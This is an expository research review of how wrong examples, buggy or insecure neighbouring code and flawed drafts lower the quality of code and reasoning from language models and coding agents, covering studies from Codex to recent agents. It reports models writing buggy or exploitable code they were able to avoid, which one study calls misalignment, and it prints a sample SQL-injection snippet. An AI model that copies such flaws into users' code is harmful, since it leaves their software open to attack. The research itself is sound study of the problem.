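A drop in accuracy after a wrong example does not prove that the error caused the drop. To show that it did, an experimenter needs a comparison example that is correct but equally unusual. Without one, the best substitute is to change as little as possible. The wrong-equation test comes close to this because it leaves the wording alone, and it produced a small loss on arithmetic. Wang and colleagues rewrote most of each rationale, so if the strange text itself lowered accuracy, their nine-point drop overstates the effect of invalid logic in that prompt.

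### Mistakes marked as mistakes

In all these experiments the prompt presented the bad steps as if they were good. A user could instead say which steps are wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave the model four demonstrations, each with a correct explanation followed by a bad one under the heading "Wrong Explanation". They used software to make the bad explanations by shuffling the numbers and names within each correct one. Adding the wrong explanations to the correct ones raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, from 69.2% to 79.0% on 500 GSM8K problems and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle.

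Before settling on shuffled numbers, Chia and colleagues tried five kinds of bad explanation, using the categories that Wang and colleagues had defined. The two papers can therefore be set side by side. Each figure is the change in GSM8K score, in points, compared with a prompt that has only correct steps:

| What is wrong with the steps | Unmarked, replacing the correct steps (text-davinci-002) | Marked as wrong, beside the correct steps (GPT-3.5-Turbo) |
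|---|---|---|
| Invalid logic | −9.0 | +6.8 |
| Numbers in the wrong order | −12.7 | +10.4 |
| Numbers unrelated to the question | −21.0 | +10.6 |
| Wording in the wrong order | −22.7 | +9.6 |
| Wording from another problem | −15.7 | +11.0 |

All five kinds of error lowered the score when unmarked and raised it when marked. But the marked prompts also kept the correct steps and went to a different, stronger model, which is a large flaw in the comparison. The correct steps alone might have prevented the drop, even without a heading marking the errors. A cleaner test would give one model the same correct and incorrect steps twice, changing only whether the heading identifies the incorrect ones.

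The results in the right-hand column also raise doubts about what the model learned. Chia and colleagues argue that ordinary prompts don't show a model which mistakes to avoid. If the gain came from learning this, the most realistic mistakes should have helped most. But invalid logic, the most realistic of the five, helped least, and text copied from another problem helped most. The model may have benefited from a sharper contrast between good and bad explanations, or simply from a longer prompt.

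Neither hypothesis about imitation predicts much harm from marked mistakes. Under task inference, the heading makes clear what the user wants. Under competence imitation, the model should write well because it matches an author competent enough to identify the mistakes. An instruction to write correct code, placed before buggy examples, states the goal but doesn't show that the author can tell good code from bad.

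Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, turned the mistakes into written advice. Their method, LEAP, has four steps:

1. The model attempts each demonstration question 15 times without examples, with some randomness, and the researchers keep the attempts whose final answer is wrong.
2. The model sees each wrong attempt next to the correct solution and writes down what went wrong and what principle would avoid it.
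3. In one version of the method, the model condenses these notes into about five general principles.
4. The researchers put the principles in front of the original, correct demonstrations and use that prompt for every test question.

LEAP's final prompt contains written principles but no wrong solutions. One principle for DROP, a reading task with calculations, was to round numbers only at the end. GPT-4 rose from 72.05% to 79.55% on that task. Most other gains were much smaller, such as 93.6% to 94.2% on GSM8K, and some models got worse. Gemini Pro fell from 28.25% to between 23.70% and 25.50% on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts. In preliminary tests, open-source models wrote useful principles but did not follow them. Zhang and colleagues compared LEAP only with ordinary correct examples, so the results do not show whether the gains came from the mistakes or from having any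 written advice. All the models they tested are now outdated.

Marking did not help with labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, showed models their own earlier guesses beside the right answers:

```
Review: Lovely, another hour in the queue.
Predicted label: positive
Correct label: negative
```

For each new text, the prompt ended with the model's first guess, and the model had to supply the correct label. The researchers tested this method on 17 classification datasets with four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, using eight examples. It did about as well as ordinary demonstrations when none of the examples contained a mistake. It did significantly worse when at least a quarter of them did, and its performance fell further as that share grew. Preliminary runs with Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results. Showing the misclassified examples with only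 their correct labels also did no better than using easier examples.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confuse the model about the task, but the model may instead have learned a rule that fits the examples. Suppose its first guess is right for 80% of new reviews. If all eight examples show a wrong guess, "change the predicted label" fits every example, and a model that followed this rule on a two-label task would be right only 20% of the time. The word "predicted" indicates that the first label may be wrong, but a prompt made up of mistakes greatly overstates how often it is wrong. Worked solutions avoid this problem when the prompt gives bad explanations only for the demonstrations, because the model then has no first attempt at the new question to overturn.

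## Buggy or careless example code placed before a new function

A buggy function creates less doubt about the task than a wrong label does, and a finished function doesn't constrain the next one. A model can read a faulty sorting function and still write a correct function for counting vowels. A bug inside an unfinished function is a different problem, because the model has to build on it. If the new function is still worse than it would have been without the buggy code, the cause must be how the model responds to that code.

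### The Codex experiment

Chen and colleagues tested this in 2021 on their Codex models, all now outdated. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each has a docstring, a correct solution and several unit tests, which run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The experiment used 158 of the problems and had four steps:

1. The researchers took the first 30 problems in alphabetical order of function name and wrote one subtly wrong solution for each.
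2. For each problem in the test, they drew three of these 30 at random, never the problem itself, and pasted them above the new docstring. In one condition the three examples had correct solutions, and in another they had the buggy ones. A third condition had no examples.
3. In some prompts they added a comment just before the new docstring, telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.
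4. Models of different sizes wrote the new function at a temperature of 0.2, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most probable tokens. The unit tests then decided whether the function was right.

The paper prints a sample prompt with three buggy examples. One of the functions should sort the letters within each word of a sentence and keep the words in order:

```python
def anti_shuffle(s):
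    return " ".join(["".join(sorted(list(s))) for i in s.split(" ")])
```

The function has `list(s)` where it should have `list(i)`, so it sorts the whole sentence once for every word. It still works on single words, so it gets two of the three examples in its docstring right. Another function in the prompt should return the planets between two given planets, but it fails when the first planet is farther from the sun than the second. The new problem is unrelated to both functions and asks for the fewest changes that would turn a list into a palindrome.

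The models passed fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap widened as the models grew. The comment asking for correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues plotted these results as curves and do not state the pass rates in the text. For scale, the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems on its first attempt in a separate test that used only the docstring and a higher temperature.

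Correct and buggy examples make a good comparison because they share the same kind of docstring and format. The condition without examples is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues report that Codex also wrote significantly worse code than it could in that condition, but correct examples may have helped for the same reasons they help in classification, for instance by showing what a finished answer looks like.

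These results fit poorly with the task-inference hypothesis. The new docstring states the task and often gives sample inputs and outputs, so three buggy functions before it should hardly change which task the model infers. The comment should have removed any remaining ambiguity. But adding a comment is a weak test for this model, because Codex was trained on public code without instruction tuning and would treat the comment as more text to continue. In public code, a remark about bugs in the previous functions probably appears most often in files that do have bugs.

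### A gap that grows while the code gets better

Larger Codex models wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) stresses this point in its review of earlier work, noting that only performance relative to bug-free prompts got worse as model size increased. The researchers ran a public contest to find examples of inverse scaling, in which a model does worse on a task as it gets better at predicting text.

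They classify the result as "unwanted imitation", because bugs in the training data tend to be followed by more bugs. A larger model predicts the data better, so it should learn this pattern more fully.

The gap in percentage points between scores after correct and buggy examples can grow with model size even if larger models are no easier to mislead. Suppose buggy examples make every model fail a fifth of the problems it would otherwise solve. A small model that solves 10% of problems after correct examples then drops to 8%, and a large one that solves 40% drops to 32%, so the gap grows from 2 points to 8. The Codex curves would support the claim that susceptibility grows with size only if larger models lost a larger *share* of their correct solutions.

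Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, if developers scaled up models, data and training time. Results from later models are some reason for caution about such forecasts. McKenzie and colleagues report that performance on seven of their 11 prize-winning tasks began to recover in the largest PaLM model. GPT-4 also improved on a test of simple logic, the only winning task they had classed as unwanted imitation. They still found it hard to predict whether such failures would disappear with scale.

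### Could Codex do better, and could it tell what the user wanted?

Chen and colleagues concluded from the experiment that Codex was misaligned by their definition because it could have written better code and could detect that the user wanted it.

The pass rate after correct examples is good evidence for the first condition. The model passed more tests after these examples, even though they solved unrelated problems and so could not have given the answer away.

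In the second condition, Chen and colleagues added a comment instructing the model to write correct code, and they assumed that a little fine-tuning could teach it to detect such an instruction. This is almost certainly true, but it requires very little of the model, since a simple text search could also find the comment. Detecting the comment is different from detecting bugs, and a model that can't tell good code from bad can't do much to follow the instruction.

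It isn't clear how well Codex could tell buggy examples from correct ones. In a separate security test, the same researchers found that it was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary scanning tools. But its pass rate depended on which kind of example was in the prompt, so it must have responded to some difference between them. That difference may have been the bugs themselves or something that came with them, such as shorter or cruder code. A stricter test would ask the model which of two solutions is wrong, then check whether it still writes worse code after the wrong solutions it has identified.

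The definition usefully avoids the question of whether a language model has intentions. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the word applies, and that Codex is better described as continuing its prompt than as helping its user. They therefore expected it to follow confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, regardless of its abilities. They also expected it to add some flaws after fairly good prompts.

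### Were the prompts merely unusual?

Chen and colleagues doubted that unusual input alone explained the drop, because the bugs they chose are common in public code, such as off-by-one errors and single-character mistakes in code that compiles and often runs without raising an error.

Their training data partly supports this. They trained a version of Codex to write docstrings for existing code, and one of the docstrings it produced was "I just found this function online". *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that bugs are familiar to code models. The models were trained on fewer buggy lines than fixed ones, yet they wrote the buggy versions far more often, especially when the training data contained only the buggy version. The test lines came from simple bugs that programmers later fixed, which may make bugs look easier to generate than they usually are.

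The Codex prompts were still odd, because each had three careful docstrings with worked examples above code that contradicted them. A programmer who writes such docstrings would probably have noticed. At least one of the bugs also seems cruder than the description suggests, since the third function in the sample prompt, as printed in the paper, ends with a line that is not valid Python. The correct examples cannot control for this kind of oddity, because their docstrings and code agree.

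A better control uses bad code that nobody wrote for the experiment. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from publicly reported security flaws in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they removed the code that had contained the flaw and asked a model to write it again from a description that said what it should do but never mentioned security. They then ran functional tests and a working attack on each result to count those that worked but were still open to attack.

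In 74 of the tasks, the same project contained other code with the same weakness. When the researchers inserted one such piece into the prompt, the share of working but exploitable code rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points across three models. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised it by only 0.6 points. The inserted code came from a real project and the prompt stayed the same length, so artificial code or a longer prompt does not explain the rise. The prompt also contained the project's own safeguard against the flaw, such as a function that checks input, but this correct example did not cancel out the bad one.

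### An insecure function next door

Security flaws suit these experiments because they can leave a program working normally, and researchers can find them with an attack or a scanning tool. In an early experiment reported in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that then ran on a version of Codex, to complete a Python function that removes an email address from all of a site's mailing lists.

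The risk in this function is SQL injection. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. If the function pastes a visitor's text straight into a SQL command, the visitor can type text that the database will run as part of that command. The secure version passes the text separately, so the database treats it only as data.

The researchers changed one thing in the file at a time and counted how many of Copilot's valid suggestions were vulnerable. These are ten of the 17 versions they tested:

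| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Secure database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| Vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 |
| Author given as Andrey Petrov, who leads a very popular Python library | 4 of 25 |
| Author given as Hammond Pearce, who led the study | 11 of 24 |
| Tabs used in place of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Misspelled names and comments | 13 of 23 |
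| Task comment begins "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Comment added about a fixed SQL injection vulnerability | 12 of 25 |
| Task comment deleted | 13 of 25 |

The two versions with a neighbouring database function showed the clearest differences. Nearly every suggestion was insecure when the function above was insecure, and none was when it was secure. Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. If every suggestion had an independent 24% chance of being vulnerable, as in the unchanged file, a batch of 25 would contain between 2 and 10 vulnerable suggestions about 97% of the time. The result with Pearce's name differs from the unchanged file's by five suggestions, and the result with Petrov's name differs by two, so they are weak evidence that Copilot inferred anything from who wrote the code.

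The comments about security, "in a secure manner" and the note about a fixed vulnerability, both came with more vulnerable suggestions than the unchanged file. This fits the explanation above for why the comment had so little effect in the Codex experiment, which is that such remarks tend to appear in code with problems. Misspellings may also signal a careless author, or they may have made the file harder for the model to process.

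The neighbouring function was also a database function, so Copilot could copy the way it built its command. This explains the function's effect more simply than imitation of a careless author does. Pearce and colleagues did not test whether carelessness spreads from one kind of work to another, for example by adding a function that stored passwords badly.

Later assistants have the same weakness even with code that never runs. Programmers often disable old code by turning it into a comment. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, on files containing defective commented-out code. Both tools wrote more defective code as a result, up to 58.17%. Besides copying defects, they completed ones that the commented-out code contained only in part. Instructing the tools to ignore that code reduced defects by at most 21.84%.

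### What coding agents take from a repository

Current coding agents choose much of their own prompt. An agent is a language model that uses tools to search a repository (the folder that holds a project's code), read and edit files, and run programs. Everything it reads becomes part of its prompt, so existing code can serve as an example even if nobody presents it as one.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the Codex experiment on current models, though with security flaws instead of ordinary bugs. Agents had to write a small web service in a folder that already held up to five finished ones. The new service did not depend on the others, and the prompt did not mention them. The finished services came in secure and insecure versions, both of which passed all the functional tests. Each agent attempted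 each of the 96 tasks three times per condition.

The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of services that were both correct and secure, compared with an empty folder. Opus 5's gain and Sol's loss are calculated from the published averages and gaps.

| Model running the agent | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 |
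| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 |

The losses are small, between 6 and 13 services for each agent with 288 attempts per condition, and any one of them might be due to chance. But all three models showed a loss, and the effects grew in both directions when the researchers increased the number of neighbours from one to five and told the agents to follow the existing style.

The losses were far larger in a second experiment with existing C and C++ projects, where the agent had to fill in missing code that could cause a memory error. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary check or lacked it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and resisted the known attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code had the check, and in 42% when it did not. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points and the smallest was 25.0.

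The agents could have written secure code in either version, since the project's real fix stopped the attack in both when Sun and colleagues inserted it. These projects had no neutral version, so the gap combines the harm from insecure neighbours with the help from secure ones. A secure neighbour also contains the check that the agent needs, so the 91% partly measures how well Sol copies a check. Sun and colleagues used only 20 pairs of tasks and selected projects that had similar code elsewhere. The figures show what can happen when an agent has similar code to follow, which a typical programming task may not offer.

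Sun and colleagues suggest that agents pass on more flaws when a task requires them to rely on existing code. An agent adding missing code to an unfamiliar C project must read the surrounding files to learn how the project does things, while an agent writing an independent web service doesn't need to open the neighbouring folders.

The security of the new service changed only slightly when the neighbouring services had flaws that could not occur in it. Agents therefore seem to reuse the particular pattern that fits the task rather than match the general carefulness of the code around them. If they matched general carefulness, any badly secured neighbour should have made the new service less secure.

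### Agents that recognise what they copied

Chen and colleagues assumed that Codex could tell what its user wanted. Sun and colleagues tested a more relevant ability by asking the agents to review their own vulnerable code. On average, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers instead asked them to explain their choice, they attributed it to following other code in the repository in 76.5% of cases.

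The explanations are weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent asked for its reasons afterward can produce a plausible story whether or not it is true. The review is better evidence, but the request to look for bugs gave the agent a hint it did not have while writing. Even so, in about seven cases out of ten the agent knew enough to see the flaw. Under the 2021 definition, these cases look like misalignment, while the rest may be inability.

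The agents also wrote more secure services when the folder was empty and the prompt included a general reminder to follow security best practices, so they did not need an example to write safer code. Reminders help less on harder problems. In the 145 tasks from real projects, Yu and colleagues found that a reminder raised the share of secure code by only 1.3 points and slightly lowered the share of working code, because some programs began to reject legitimate input. Many of these tasks depend on project-specific rules, such as which staff may change a patient's record, that a general reminder cannot supply.

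Agents rarely searched for such rules. In the same study, 71% of their searches named functions, formats and the like, and only 9% named anything related to security. They came across the relevant safeguard in 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks where the project contained similar insecure code, they came across that code in 43% to 51% of runs. Working but exploitable code was more common in runs where the agent had seen the insecure code (61.6% against 48.4%), although those runs may have differed in other ways.

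Imitation accounts for only part of the insecure code. Yu and colleagues sorted the working but exploitable programs by likely reason and found that 19% resembled an insecure example in the prompt, while for 44% the prompt contained no suitable safeguard. Even when agents had seen the safeguard in an example, they failed to use it 41% of the time.

### House style and inherited defects

A programmer who asks for a new function in an old project usually wants it to match what is there. In this example, the first function is already in the file and the second is new:

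```python
def getOrders(db, email):
    q = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '%s'" % email
    return db.execute(q).fetchall()

def countRefunds(db, email):
    """Return how many refunds this customer has had."""
```

Most Python programmers would write `get_orders`, but the project uses capitals inside names, so a good continuation leaves `countRefunds` as it is and might well reuse the short name `q`. It should not copy the second line's way of inserting the email address, which is an SQL injection flaw. A good body would be:

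```python
    q = "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM refunds WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(q, (email,)).fetchone()[0]
```

The new function now looks like its neighbour and is safer. It is hard for a model to tell which features to copy, because the naming convention and the security flaw both appear in the file as things this project does. A maintainer could separate them by asking whether they would change each one in the old code if someone pointed it out. They would probably keep the names and fix the query.

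Sun and colleagues tried to influence this separation with instructions. In one, they told the agents to explore how the repository organizes its code and follow the same structure and style, without mentioning security. This made the agents more secure next to secure services and less secure next to insecure ones. For GLM 5.3, the loss from insecure neighbours doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points.

Another instruction, similar to the comment in the Codex experiment, told the agents to be careful when using existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. This time the models had extensive instruction tuning. With this warning, Claude Opus 5 did as well as it had in an empty folder, GLM 5.3 recovered part of its loss, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. Secure surrounding code also helped less with the warning than with the instruction to follow the style, so the agents apparently relied less on all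 existing code, whether secure or insecure. In the C and C++ projects, the warning narrowed the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code, but every agent still did worse with insecure code.

There is much less evidence about untidy code than about insecure code. A "code smell" is a feature that makes a program harder to maintain without breaking it, such as a very long function or old code left in comments. A search of research papers found no controlled experiment that varied the smells, names or comments in a repository and measured how many carried over into an assistant's new code.

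Such an experiment would need to subtract the code smells that models produce even without flawed code in the prompt. In *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025), three models wrote 1,000 functions each from a plain description, with no repository in the prompt, and their code still contained many smells. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that the smells in generated code closely track those in human code, and suggests that they come from the training data. The same applies to security, since Codex often chose weak encryption settings when nothing insecure came before the request, with no clear trend by model size.

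Field data cannot separate these sources. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) reports a 25% rise in code complexity in open-source projects that adopted Cursor. The assistant may have continued habits already present in those projects, introduced habits from its training, or let people write more code than they had time to clean up.

Agents also fail to follow existing code when they should. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) examined code that agents had submitted to projects and found that the agents often ignored existing functions and wrote new ones that did the same job. These duplicates can be hard to spot because their code looks different, and reviewers tended to react to them neutrally or positively. The agent loses the benefit of the project's tested code, and if both versions contain the same bug, a developer who fixes the original may not know that the duplicate needs fixing too.

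## Bugs in the code that the model must continue

A model that continues an unfinished function can't ignore its mistakes, as it could have done with the finished functions in the Codex experiment, because the completed function will run every line that is already there. In this draft, the loop subtracts where it should add:

```python
def total(numbers):
    """Return the sum of the numbers."""
    s = 0
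    for x in numbers:
        s -= x
```

Almost any programmer would end such a function with `return s`, which gives −5 for the list [2, 3]. Ending it with `return -s` gives 5 and is correct for every list. The model could also add a second, correct loop and return its result. The programmer would probably prefer to change `-=` to `+=`, but a tool that only adds text after the cursor cannot do that.

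The docstring makes the task clear, but the model has to notice the bug and write an ending that makes up for it. A wrong ending doesn't show that the model is copying the author's carelessness, because a competent programmer would write `return s` after a correct loop. Better evidence of copying would be new mistakes in the ending that would break the function even if the loop were correct.

### Two sets of flawed drafts

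Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, built two datasets to measure how well models handle such drafts. Let p be a correct draft, p′ the same draft after a small change, and c an ending. The change is a "potential bug" if, for some ending c,

p + c does what the description asks, but p′ + c does not

In the example, p has `+=`, p′ has `-=`, and c is `return s`. The bug in p′ is only potential because ending the draft with `return -s` would make the program correct.

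The first dataset, buggy-HumanEval, uses the HumanEval problems from the Codex work. A program replaced one operator in each correct solution with its opposite, such as `+` with `-` or `==` with `!=`, and kept the altered solution only if it failed a test. It then cut the solution at the altered line and at each later line except the last, so one changed operator could produce several drafts. This gave 1,896 drafts from 107 problems. For comparison, the researchers cut each original solution at the same points.

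The second dataset, buggy-FixEval, uses real mistakes from programming contests. The researchers took a rejected submission and the same person's next accepted one, and cut both in half. They kept a pair only if the two halves differed by fewer than 20 characters, and checked the remaining pairs by hand, which left 292. One problem asks for the plural of a word in an invented language, where words ending in "s" take "es" and all others take "s". The rejected draft reads:

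```python
s = input()
if s[len(s)-1] != s:
```

The code is missing quotation marks around the final `s`, so it compares the word's last letter with the whole word. This condition is true for any word longer than one letter, so the obvious ending adds a plain "s" even to words that already end in one. A model could still succeed by checking the last letter again inside the branch.

Dinh and colleagues tested CodeGen and InCoder, two families of code models that are now outdated. Each model wrote 100 endings per draft, and its pass rate is the chance that a single ending passes all the tests, averaged over problems. For four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters, the pass rate on buggy-HumanEval fell from 41.1–54.9% with correct drafts to 0.5–3.1% with flawed ones. On buggy-FixEval it fell from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%. All four did better with no draft than with a flawed one, scoring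 3.9–9.3% on buggy-HumanEval and 2.9–8.6% on buggy-FixEval.

Some of this collapse comes from how the researchers chose the drafts. Both datasets contain only drafts whose original ending no longer works, so a model that writes that ending always fails. For buggy-FixEval, the researchers also removed 141 pairs in which the flawed half had no branches, loops or output, because a model could ignore such a draft. They kept 25 pairs in which the draft was already bound to give a wrong answer for some input, for example by printing it, which no ending can fix. The scores therefore describe drafts that are hard to complete correctly, and don't estimate what happens after a typical bug.

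Larger models lost more points but a smaller share of their pass rate. On buggy-HumanEval, the gap in pass rate between correct and flawed drafts was 42 points for CodeGen with 350 million parameters, 52 with 2 billion and 65 with 16 billion. With flawed drafts, the smallest model kept about 2% of its original pass rate and the other two kept about 6%. On buggy-FixEval, the models kept 9%, 11% and 16%, from smallest to largest. These shares should have fallen with size if larger models were more easily misled by bad code.

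### Ignoring the flaw, or failing to get around it

Dinh and colleagues found two common kinds of failure by the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen on buggy-HumanEval. In the first, the model ignores the flaw. They counted a case as this kind if the model's most frequent ending was the same for the flawed draft as for the correct one, which was true of 90% of the drafts. In the second, the model's endings change but still fail. They give no figure for the second kind, but by their measure it can cover at most the remaining 10%.

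One of the problems asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The correct solution compares every pair of positions and uses `!=` to avoid comparing a number with itself. When the researchers changed this to `==` and cut the draft off after the next line, which calculates the distance, CodeGen mostly continued as if nothing were wrong. The finished function compares each number only with itself, finds a distance of zero, and reports a close pair for any non-empty list.

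When the draft stopped right after the changed condition, the model sometimes found a way out. This is its solution with shorter variable names:

```python
for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
    for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
        if i == j:
            continue
        if abs(a - b) < threshold:
            return True
return False
```

The `continue` skips the case where the two positions are the same, so the reversed condition is now correct. When the draft ran one line further, through the distance calculation, the model could still have written `continue` next and compared the numbers outside the branch, but its most common completion ignored the change. Across the dataset, models also did best when the bug was on or near the draft's last line.

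The second kind of failure occurred in a function that should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The researchers had changed the balance update from `+=` to `-=`. CodeGen responded to the change by writing a different ending from its usual one, but the finished function still failed the test for an account with two deposits and no withdrawals.

To test whether the endings themselves were bad, Dinh and colleagues took the endings that CodeGen-2B had written for flawed drafts and attached them to the correct drafts. On buggy-HumanEval, 40.8% of these programs passed, compared with 54.9% when the model wrote its endings for the correct drafts. Most of the model's ability was therefore intact, which is evidence against competence imitation. The comparison understates the quality of the endings, because a successful workaround such as `return -s` fails when attached to a correct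 loop.

The same experiment on buggy-FixEval gave only 4.6%, against 37.8%. Dinh and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the models fail to react to the flaw, but only the buggy-HumanEval figures support this. On the real submissions, most of the endings failed even after the flaw was removed. The model may have written worse code after a careless beginning, as competence imitation predicts. But a rejected draft can differ from the accepted one in several places, and the two halves may stop at different points in the program, so an ending written for one may not fit the other. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

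### Discarding or rewriting the draft

Dinh and colleagues tried three repairs, none of which required further training. The simplest was to discard the draft and let the model start from the problem description, which removes the bug along with everything useful in the draft.

Another was to rewrite the suspicious line before continuing. To find it, they compared the probability that a code model gave each token in the draft with the probability of its favourite token at that point:

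suspicion = P(most probable token) − P(token in the draft)

In the close-numbers function, for example, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to `!=` and 0.01 to the draft's `==`, so the `==` has a suspicion of 0.94, the difference between the two. InCoder-6B, a model that can fill a gap in the middle of a text, then rewrites the line with the most suspicious token. Choosing the line this way picked the right one about 82% of the time on buggy-HumanEval and 53% on buggy-FixEval.

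The last repair let the model finish the program and then passed the result to RealiT, a separate model trained to correct errors such as wrong operators and misused variables. The table gives first-attempt pass rates, in per cent, for two sizes of CodeGen:

| Method | buggy-HumanEval, 2B | buggy-HumanEval, 16B | buggy-FixEval, 2B | buggy-FixEval, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the correct draft | 54.9 | 68.9 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
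| Continue the flawed draft | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Discard the draft | 9.3 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| Rewrite the suspicious line, then continue | 24.9 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| Continue, then repair the whole program | 23.6 | 24.1 | 4.7 | 7.7 |

On buggy-HumanEval, the best repair left the 2-billion-parameter model 30 points below its score with correct drafts, and the 16-billion-parameter model 45 points below. Both rewriting methods worked much better on the artificial bugs, which involve a single operator, the kind of error RealiT was built for. On the real mistakes, discarding the draft worked best for both models.

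The suspicion score's success on single operators suggests that code models often assign a very low probability to an error like the `==`, using the same kind of probabilities that determine the next word. But when a model continues the code, it predicts what comes after the `==`, and nothing in that procedure makes it reconsider the operator. Low probability is also an unreliable sign of an error, because correct but unusual code gets a low probability too.

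An assistant doesn't know in advance which drafts are flawed, so the effect of these fixes on correct drafts matters too. On correct buggy-HumanEval drafts, rewriting the suspicious line lowered CodeGen-2B's score from 54.9% to 49.6%, and repairing the finished program lowered it to 27.7%. Rewriting gains 21.8 points on a flawed draft and loses 5.3 on a correct one, so it raises the average score only if more than about one draft in five has a flaw of this kind. For repairing the finished program, the break-even point is 57%. Rewriting only when the suspicion was very high reduced the loss on correct drafts. With a threshold of 0.9 on buggy-FixEval, the score was 37.0% on correct drafts, close to the 37.8% without rewriting, and 7.2% on flawed ones.

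### Bugs that come from the training data

Models also write buggy code when the prompt has no bugs. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 126 studies and lists the quality of the training data among the main influences on how many bugs a model produces. A model that writes a bug after a buggy prompt might therefore have written one anyway.

This cannot explain the results on buggy-HumanEval. The model, its training and the problem were the same in both conditions, and only one operator in the prompt differed. If anything, the training data caused the opposite error, because the model kept writing the usual ending, which was correct for the original code but not for the changed code.

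The rival explanation fits other results better. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, from the 350-million-parameter CodeGen to GPT-4o, on 546 places in open-source Java projects where a programmer had written a bug and later fixed it. The prompt contained the code before the buggy line, and the model had to write the next line. The researchers compared that line with the historical bug and the historical fix, without running the code. They counted it as matching whichever it resembled more, or neither if it was too unlike both.

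On average, each model wrote 151 lines that matched the fix or were closer to it than to the bug, and 149 that matched the bug or were closer to it. GPT-4o reproduced the exact fix 151 times and the exact bug 152 times. GPT-4 wrote the exact correct line in 12.27% of these places, compared with 29.85% for similar lines without a recorded bug in the same files. According to the abstract, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the counts in the paper's table give 415 out of 1,043, or 39.8%.

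The near-even split between fixes and bugs is weaker evidence than the exact matches. A bug and its fix often differ by a few characters, so a line that only resembles both will be closer to one or the other almost by accident. But GPT-4o is very unlikely to have written 152 historical bugs character for character by chance, and Guo and colleagues attribute such matches to memorised training data.

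A test on newer bugs, from October 2021 to September 2023, partly supports this. These bugs were less likely to be in the training data, and GPT-4o's exact copies fell from 27.84% of its lines to 6.16%. But the share of lines that matched or leaned towards the bug fell only from 33.7% to 29.9%. Memory can explain the exact copies but not all the near misses, some of which may occur because the code is hard to get right at these points. In one example, the programmer set `iterator2` from the object `p1` instead of `p2`, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It may have remembered the line, or it may have repeated the code for `iterator1`, as the programmer probably did.

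*Model See, Model Do?* measures memorization more directly, because its researchers could check what the models had been trained on. They took 16,899 pairs of a one-statement Java bug and its fix, and searched for both versions in The Stack v2, a public collection of code. The collection contained neither version for 67% of the pairs, both for 13%, only the fix for 14%, and only the bug for 7%. The models were three sizes of StarCoder2 (3, 7 and 15 billion parameters) and two small models, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3, all trained at least partly on that collection. As in Guo and colleagues' test, the prompt stopped just before the line in question. Each model wrote five completions.

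The models' tendency to write the bug, mentioned in the previous section, did not depend only on having seen it in training. They favored the bug over the fix even when the training data contained neither version, so they can't have been reciting it. After all, a human who had written the same preceding code went on to write the bug. The three sizes of StarCoder2 differed very little.

The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 gave the fix a higher typical probability per token (the geometric mean) than the bug in 62% of pairs if it had seen only the fix, 57% if it had seen neither and 44% if it had seen only the bug. The fix was favoured in all groups when measured by the probability of the least likely token. The researchers conclude that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable but can still write the bug.

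Length may be a simpler explanation for part of this. The probability of writing a whole line is the product of its token probabilities, so longer lines tend to be less probable. Suppose a buggy line has 6 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, and the fix has 10 tokens with 0.65 each. Each token of the fix is more probable, but the model writes the buggy line with a probability of 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047 and the fix with 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013, so the bug appears more than three times as often. Fixes were only slightly longer on average in this dataset, and where the training data contained only the bug, the fix was longer in just 48% of pairs.

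Neither study's prompts contained the bug that the researchers were looking for, so both studies concern memory and difficult code. Their results make it harder to interpret a flaw in a model's code for a real project, because the surrounding code may be bad and the model may also have seen that project in training. This problem doesn't affect experiments that vary only the prompt.

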